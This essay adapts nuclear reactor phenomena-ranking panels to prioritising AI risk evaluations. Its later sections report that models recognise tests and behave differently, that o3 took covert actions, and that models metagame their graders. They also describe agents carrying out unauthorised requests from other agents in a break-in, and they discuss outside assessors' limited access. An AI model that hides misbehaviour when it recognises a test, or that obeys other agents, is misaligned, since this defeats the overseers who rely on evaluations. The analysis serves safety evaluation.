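Panellists could define the number as the share of the original uncertainty that research has removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers once thought the share of helium bypassing the fuel was between 5% and 25%, and that experiments have narrowed this to a range of 14 percentage points. A panellist who starts from the engineers' original range would say that research has removed 6 of 20 points, or 30%. A panellist who starts from a range of 0% to 100% would say that it has removed 86 of 100 points, or 86%. The same evidence would then lead the first panellist to rate knowledge as low or medium and the second to rate it as high.

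The reactor panellists disagreed about what the knowledge score should measure. Some thought it should describe how much is known about a phenomenon, regardless of its importance, while others thought it should show whether more work was needed. For example, some rated knowledge of heat conduction in the core as high for accidents in which conduction hardly matters, and lower for accidents in which it controls the fuel temperature, although the graphite is the same. They also disagreed about whether to lower the score because the reactor's design was unfinished.

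It is sensible to rate knowledge by what the decision requires, as with METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was imprecise but sufficient. But mixing ratings of this kind with ratings of how much is known causes problems. If some panel members lower the knowledge score because a phenomenon is important, then "high importance, low knowledge" partly counts importance twice. A panel could avoid this by asking separately how much is known and whether that is enough for the decision. The fire panel's more concrete definitions would also help.

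### Comparing phenomena in pairs

*Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2006) compares several ranking tables for the same accident, a large pipe break, in similar reactors. The tables listed noticeably different phenomena, which the paper calls "a serious issue". They differ partly because panels define "phenomenon" differently. Some list only physical processes such as boiling, while others include the state of a component or the reactor's condition before the accident. The paper suggests a shared master list, and an international list of 67 phenomena already covers the physical processes.

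A shared list wouldn't determine the ranks. To set them, they use the *analytic hierarchy process*, a method Thomas Saaty developed for complex decisions. They argue that people can compare two things fairly well but become much worse at ranking a group once it has more than four or five members. Experts therefore compare the phenomena two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale up to 9.

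Suppose an expert compares three influences on the temperature of a reactor vessel. The judgements in this table are invented, and each number measures how much more important the item on the left is than the item at the top.

| | Radiation | Moving air | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Moving air | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dust | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights come from multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root (because there are three items), and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The cube roots are 2.29, 0.87 and 0.50, so radiation gets 62.5% of the importance, moving air 23.8% and dust 13.7%.

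The method also reveals contradictions. If radiation is three times as important as moving air, and moving air is twice as important as dust, then radiation should be six times as important as dust, but the expert said four. Saaty's consistency ratio measures such discrepancies relative to those in random answers. Here it is about 0.02, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert had said that dust was twice as important as radiation, the ratio would be about 0.63, and the expert would need to reconsider the comparisons.

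The check detects only inconsistency within one person's answers. An expert can be perfectly consistent and wrong, and two consistent experts can produce opposite rankings. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Three phenomena need three comparisons, but the 26 in the reactor panel's table for normal operation would need 325, and the international list of 67 would need 2,211. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues kept the number manageable by working through one component and one phase of the accident at a time. They found the method especially useful because they had few experts. But having few experts is also a reason for caution, because a weight of 23.8% looks just as precise when it comes from a single person.

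### Adding uncertainty to importance

In their "modified" table, Gol-Mohamad and colleagues rank each phenomenon a second time, by how uncertain the models of it are. For example, the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown ranks high for importance because it strongly affects the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding, but low for uncertainty because engineers can predict it well. An important phenomenon shifts the predicted temperature itself, while an uncertain one widens the range around the prediction. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues keep a phenomenon for further analysis only if it ranks at least medium on both.

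Gol-Mohamad and colleagues tried the modified table on a test at LOFT, an experimental reactor built as a 1/60-scale model of a commercial plant. The test simulated a complete break in a main coolant pipe. The cladding reached 1,170 K, but the computer code had calculated 1,050 K. Engineers want to know which of a code's models they can trust because errors like this one make an accident look less severe than it is. The researchers describe their ranking as a demonstration and say more experts would need to confirm it, so it doesn't establish that the modified table finds faulty models better than an ordinary one.

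The uncertainty rank still depends on subjective judgement, and the direction of its scale can be confusing. One part of the paper uses low uncertainty to mean that engineers understand a phenomenon well, while another uses a low rank to mean that they understand it poorly. A panellist who followed the second definition would keep the well-understood phenomena for further study and drop the poorly understood ones.

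### Letting the safety code do the ranking

Buongiorno and Yurko (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, propose ranking processes by their influence in the computer code, which may differ from what experts expect in the real plant. They rank processes this way because they want to find out how uncertain the code's prediction is. Their follow-up uses data from separate-effect and integral-effect tests to estimate that uncertainty.

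The earlier calculation for bypass flow shows how such a ranking could work. Helium would warm by 400°C if all of it passed the fuel, and by 400 ÷ 0.85, or about 471°C, if 15% went around it. A 1% relative increase in the reactor's heat output warms the helium by another 4.7°C, while the same relative increase in bypass adds only 0.8°C, so heat output is more important by this measure. But if engineers know the heat output to within 2% and the bypass to within 3 percentage points, the resulting errors are about 9°C for heat output and 17°C for bypass, which puts bypass first. If the two errors are independent, bypass accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the prediction.

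Anyone with the code and the same inputs can repeat this calculation and get the same answer, which no panel can promise. However, the code can rank only the processes it contains. If its programmers left out bypass flow, the calculated influence of bypass flow would be zero. Engineers introduced phenomena ranking partly to decide what a code must contain, so they can't rely on the code alone to do the ranking. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues instead use the calculation later, to confirm or correct the experts' ranking.

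The 2007 reactor report allows a small comparison of this kind, because panellists sometimes cited calculations among their reasons.

| Phenomenon | Panel's importance rank | Calculated effect that the panel cited |
|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction in the graphite reflector | High | Small effect on peak fuel and vessel temperatures |
| Heat radiated by the core barrel | High* | Little difference to fuel or vessel temperatures |
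| Annealing of the fuel blocks | Medium* | A difference of about 75–100°C in peak fuel temperature |

Annealing, the process by which hot graphite recovers some of the ability to conduct heat that it lost to radiation, had the largest calculated effect of the three phenomena but the lowest rank. The panel may have had good reasons. According to one comment, a reactor company could hardly rely on annealing in a safety case, and according to another, the data are too uncertain to separate its effect. The calculations are also hard to compare because the panel cites them briefly, without the ranges they covered. Three cases are too few to show how often experts and codes disagree, but they show that a panel can know of a contrary calculation and still keep its ranking.

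### The forecasting record of AI experts

Reactor experts at least judge physical processes that stay the same from year to year. AI experts have to judge systems that keep improving, and have tended to underestimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, found that experts had forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, while AI models reached 33%.

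Experts in its 2025 study of biological risk made a larger error. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most experts didn't expect until after 2030. Tests with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done this by April 2025.

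Two cases are a small sample, and they test one kind of judgement. The biology experts were wrong about when AI would pass the test, but they may still have been right that troubleshooting is a bottleneck for someone trying to cause an epidemic. A panel that ranked bottlenecks without giving dates would have avoided the mistake, but a developer also needs the dates. If its experts expect a capability after 2030, it has little reason to pay for a test in 2025, however important they think the capability is.

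### What AI experts have been asked to rank

AI researchers have begun to collect expert priorities systematically. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published its *Expert Survey*, in which 53 specialists rated research areas in AI reliability and security. Each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas, scoring them on importance and tractability (how much progress researchers could make with a given effort). Each area's "promise" was the product of its two scores, with a maximum of 25.

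Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and research on interactions between multiple agents also ranked high. The *Expert Survey* abstract lists tests for weapons-related, cyber and deception capabilities among the best prospects. Experts had thus pointed to the kind of danger involved in the Hugging Face incident a year before it happened.

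The promise score doesn't include the state of knowledge. Tractability is closer to the fire panel's rating of how easily researchers could get new data. An area can be tractable because researchers already understand it well, or because nobody has tried the obvious experiments. Funding the second kind of area would usually be a better use of money, but both would get the same score.

Multiplying the scores also hides some of the most serious gaps. An area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while one rated 4 for both gets 16. The *Expert Survey* partly makes up for this by listing eight areas that experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. A ranking panel might have put some of these near the top, because problems that nobody knows how to study are often poorly understood.

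The small number of votes is another weakness. If each specialist had rated ten areas, for example, each area would have received about five ratings, and one enthusiast could have moved an area many places up the list.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts about 24 risks. They judged that even if organisations took cost-effective precautions, the likelihood of catastrophic harm would be above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Such high estimates are a reason to test for these risks, but they don't help a developer much in deciding which to test for first.

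MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* is more useful for this, because it shows how experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity and includes their comments. A wide spread can mean that the experts know little about a risk, or that they understand it well and know its outcome varies a great deal, as with earthquakes. A knowledge score would separate these cases.

The MIT experts rated whole risks and the IAPS experts rated whole research areas, so neither survey is a phenomena ranking. A ranking panel would take a single scenario, such as a novice trying to grow a virus with AI help, and rate the processes within it. Both surveys could still help such a panel draw up its first list.

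### Disagreements that stay inside the company

Companies make similar judgements when they choose threat models, but seldom publish those judgements. OpenAI publishes the resulting categories and thresholds, but not whether its Safety Advisory Group was unanimous or as badly split as the reactor panel was over cavity air. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cyber capability, it published a good deal of evidence but only one overall verdict.

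The NRC panel can therefore look less reliable than a company's experts only because it published its votes. A company's staff might agree more because they share data and talk every day, but they might also agree because they share assumptions or because the most senior person spoke first. Outsiders can't tell which, so the staff's apparent agreement shouldn't count as evidence that threat modelling is more reliable.

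Defenders of phenomena ranking are largely right that others can correct a poor score if they can see it, but someone has to be responsible for revising the table, or published mistakes will go uncorrected. Everything above about split votes, absent panellists and contrary calculations comes from the panel's own report, and an engineer who wants to reopen the question of cavity air knows which three reasons to answer. Yet the reflector kept its high rank even though the panel printed a contrary calculation right beside it.

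Insiders can still correct a hidden judgement, and they sometimes know far more than a public panel would. OpenAI's staff, for example, distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and built a new test without outside pressure. But insiders can correct only what they notice, and the Hugging Face incident showed that what they notice doesn't always reach the leaders who could act on it.

A developer could get much of the benefit without revealing dangerous details. It could have several specialists rate each threat model separately before they discuss it, then publish how many threat models they rated and how many of those one specialist rated high and another rated low. If they disagreed this way on 13 out of 20 threat models, for example, readers could judge how much weight to give the developer's priorities.

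The developer could also ask specialists for predictions that events can prove wrong. Events showed that the forecast of 14% was wrong, but they can't do the same for a rating of "medium" knowledge. Each specialist could give a range for a model's score on a coming test, chosen to contain the result 80% of the time. A narrower range would mean that the specialist claims to know more. Suppose that a specialist gives ten such ranges and only four contain the result. If the ranges really had an 80% success rate and the errors were independent, the chance of four or fewer successes would be under 1%. The developer would then have good reason to lower that person's knowledge ratings. New models appear so often that the developer could collect ten results within a year or two, much sooner than a reactor panel could check its work.

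## Can phenomena ranking cope with adversaries and fast-changing models?

New models appear often enough to test a specialist's forecasts, but each one can also make the specialist's rankings outdated. Reactor panels had an easier subject because they ranked physical processes, such as helium leaking through gaps in the graphite, rather than the actions of an adversary. AI developers have to account for attackers who look for the weakest point, and for models that can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

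### Attackers who change their route

An ability can become more important without changing. Suppose a skilled attacker can enter a company's network by phishing, with stolen passwords or through a software flaw. An AI model improves the attacker's chances only with the software flaw. The company is considering a filter that blocks most phishing.

| Route | No filter, no AI | No filter, with AI | Filter, no AI | Filter, with AI |
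|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Stolen passwords | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Software flaw | 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Attacker's best chance | 30% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Without the filter, the model doesn't help this attacker, who would use phishing anyway. With the filter, the model raises the attacker's best chance of success by 5 percentage points. The filter cuts the success rate of phishing by 25 points, but the attacker can switch routes, so the best chance falls by only 10 points, or by 5 if the attacker has the model. If accidents struck the three routes equally often, the filter would lower the average chance of success without AI from 20% to about 12%, and nobody would have to predict a switch to another route.

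Importance also depends on who is attacking. Suppose a novice succeeds 10% of the time by phishing, 5% with stolen passwords and never through the software flaw. If the model raises success through the flaw to 25% for the novice too, the novice's best chance of success rises by 15 points even without the filter. A single importance rank for skill with software flaws would therefore be wrong for one of these attackers.

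Panels can partly address this by defining the scenario more narrowly. In the NRC's *An International Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Expert Elicitation Exercise*, six experts studied arcing faults, electrical discharges that can vaporise copper, in three scenarios with a figure of merit for each. An AI panel could choose "a novice's chance of entering a network that has a phishing filter" as its figure of merit, which fixes the actor and the defence.

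This could take a lot of work. Three actors, three levels of defence and four dangers would make 36 tables. If each had 26 phenomena, like the reactor panel's table for normal operation, every panellist would have to give 936 importance ranks. Narrowing the decision first would remove many of the tables. Gekker and colleagues do this by limiting their example to insiders.

Even a separate figure of merit for each actor treats the defences as fixed. Once a company acts on the ranking, attackers can try something else. The panel would then need another round to consider what attackers would do if the new defence worked. The NRC's exercises on reactors, fires, fuel and arcing faults don't show how well panels can do this, because they all deal with accidents. Capability thresholds have the advantage that they can account for better defences without a new ranking. For example, OpenAI's cyber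 thresholds refer to hardened targets, so testing a model against current software takes those improvements into account.

### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

The NRC has sponsored three ranking exercises on new kinds of reactor fuel and more intensive use of fuel. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains an index of AI capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median leading model stayed at the top of the index for about seven weeks. The last column of the table shows the length of each exercise divided by this median time.

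| Subject | Panel exercise | Final report | Approximate time from start to report | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium-coated fuel cladding | April 2019 | June 2019 | 2 months | 1 |
| New fuels in severe accidents | September 2020 to April 2021 | April 2021 | 7 months | 4 |
| Fuel that fragments and disperses | October 2023 to March 2024 | May 2024 | 7 months | 4 |

The comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the one it replaces, and many phenomena don't depend on which model leads. For example, a novice needs laboratory equipment whichever model gives the advice. The 2007 reactor panel ranked phenomena for a plant whose designers hadn't yet chosen the core.

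However, progress may be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that METR, after an investigation at Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

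A panel could keep up by revising only part of its table. It would record in each row which model, tools and defences the ranks assume, then reopen only the rows affected by a new model or incident. If a panel spent 20 minutes on each of 26 rows, a full ranking would take nearly nine hours of discussion, while reopening six rows would take two. The arcing-fault exercise is a partial precedent, since it followed a rise in such faults in international fire records and covered only those faults. Publication was still slow, as the NRC released the report in January 2018, eight months after its author finished the manuscript.

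A partial revision can miss rows that depend on an assumption recorded elsewhere. Several of the fire panel's ranks, for example, depended on its view that the sprinklers would be ineffective. Rows that share an assumption therefore need a common label, and the panel still needs an occasional full review to find the links it missed.

Developers can also start testing for a danger without convening a panel. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes tests for GPT-6.2 that check whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. This kind of coordination helped cause the Hugging Face break-in.

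Knowledge levels need to be revised more often than importance ranks. What engineers know about helium usually stays valid unless they change the conditions, but evidence about one AI model may not apply to the next. A cautious rule would be to lower a knowledge level by one step when a new model arrives, until testers have repeated the measurements that supported that level.

### Models that recognise a test

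Steel behaves the same way in a test rig as in a reactor under the same conditions, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied evaluation awareness with OpenAI in a September 2025 paper. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, describes two versions of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. The earlier version showed evaluation awareness 2% of the time and the later version 20.6%. Some of the training meant to improve the behaviour of o3, a different model, at least doubled its rate of evaluation awareness.

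The same collaboration tested whether training could reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but cautions that the model's better recognition of tests might have affected the results.

Test recognition could explain the fall only if o3 recognised nearly all of the tests. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and never misbehaves in those, its rate of misbehaviour in the rest is the measured rate divided by 1 − *r*. If o3 recognised 20% of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean 0.5% in the others. If it recognised 50%, the rate in the others would be 0.8%. It would have to recognise about 97% to bring the rate back up to 13%.

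Nobody knows *r*. Testers usually count how often a model mentions the test in its reasoning, which gives only a minimum. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models did this extremely rarely in its tests, but warned that they are probably sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could partly tell from the internal activity of six openly available models whether each was being evaluated. For every model, their best detector scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they act on it, and all six were fairly small.

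Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. But when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios staged to tempt it.

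Some models often engage in *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee them. OpenAI unexpectedly found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A panel therefore can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

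How test awareness affects a ranking panel's knowledge level depends on whether the panel is asking about an ability or a tendency. If Astra breaks into a browser during a test, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test, but if it fails, it may have held back. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during training in capability tests as well as in tests of behaviour, so a low capability score needs checking. For a tendency such as cheating, awareness could distort the result in either direction.

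A panel could cap the knowledge level at medium when all the evidence comes from tests that models easily recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is, so a panel could use it to apply this rule. The right level is sometimes low. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

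Testers would need evidence from outside the usual tests to raise the level again. OpenAI monitors models during real work inside the company and uses AI "auditor" agents that keep changing a task to provoke misbehaviour. It acknowledges that rare failures may not appear in ordinary use, and that simulated tool responses can reveal that a task is artificial.

Reactor engineers don't face this problem, but it isn't a reason to prefer the developers' method to phenomena ranking. A misleading test score can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, whereas a ranking table at least has a column for recording that the score is doubtful.

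### Abilities that combine

Engineers study a reactor partly by isolating its processes, and AI testers try to do the same with abilities. Gekker and colleagues note that these abilities are intertwined and hard to define. Testers could treat finding software flaws as one ability or as a separate ability for each type of flaw.

Even a well-defined ability may not predict what a model does with tools. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time in separate tests. With these same scores, the chance that an attack succeeds depends on how the model is used. If the results are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, of the time. If software around the model detects failures and allows a second attempt at each step, the success rate rises to 96% per step and about 82% for the whole attack. If five agents attack independently without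 retries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says this dependence on tools, prompts and surrounding software is one reason current results are hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. Groups of agents are even harder to understand. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, admitted to lacking good ways to understand what many agents are doing and why.

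The processes in a reactor also affect each other, so interaction alone doesn't rule out a ranking. But reactor engineers can calculate the combined effect with computer codes, and AI testers can't. AI testers therefore need to start with tests that combine tools and several agents, then test the parts separately to explain the results. A panel could still help by treating a combination, such as many agents using a shared service, as a single phenomenon and ranking it.

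### Connecting research to decisions

A ranking sets research priorities but doesn't settle whether to release a model. AI developers already have thresholds for that decision, so a combined procedure could use both:

1. The panel chooses an actor, a set of defences and a harmful outcome.
2. It lists the phenomena, drawing on incident records and published threat models, and scores their importance and the state of knowledge.
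3. For important phenomena that testers can measure well, the developer sets thresholds and commits to a response.
4. For important phenomena that testers can't measure well, the developer funds research and adopts temporary precautions, which it must justify again on a fixed date.
5. New models, incidents and defences reopen the rows they affect.

Under this procedure, OpenAI would have kept its threshold for cyber skill in June 2026. If the panel had also ranked coordination between agents as important and poorly understood, OpenAI would have had to fund an experiment and might have kept its test agents off shared services in the meantime. The renewal date would keep the precaution from becoming permanent by default. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can also reduce the trust that evaluators will need when a real danger appears.

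Developers would have a reason to call a danger unmeasurable, because a research project is less likely than a threshold to delay a release. The panel should therefore decide whether step 3 or step 4 applies. That gives whoever chooses the panel and its questions considerable power.

### Who would run the procedure?

In the United States, the NRC defines the issue and convenes the panel. A looser counterpart in AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which companies provided their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. This approach would suit a full ranking, since many phenomena apply to more than one model. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

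Outside assessors who work within a company could handle the faster revisions. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations for such work in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI selects the staff whom assessors may interview |
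| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor, but it has most of the control. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff can request more access and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what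 OpenAI refused, so readers will at least learn about some of the gaps.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argues that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

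Von Arx's objection applies especially to a ranking panel. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in May 2026, two months before the break-in. An assessor who could examine only a list of existing alignment tests might never have heard about the message board, and so couldn't have proposed a row for it.

Company control doesn't always change the findings. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of part of its August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they couldn't look for dangers in records that the company hadn't described.

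An outside body such as METR or AISI would be the better choice to convene the full panel and choose its figures of merit. Embedded assessors could revise individual rows between full rankings, provided they can add rows the developer didn't propose. The developer would still run most of the tests and make the release decision, because it has the staff and the legal responsibility.

The current terms of Transluce's agreement would leave an important gap in any published table, because results about an internal research model would go only to OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model.
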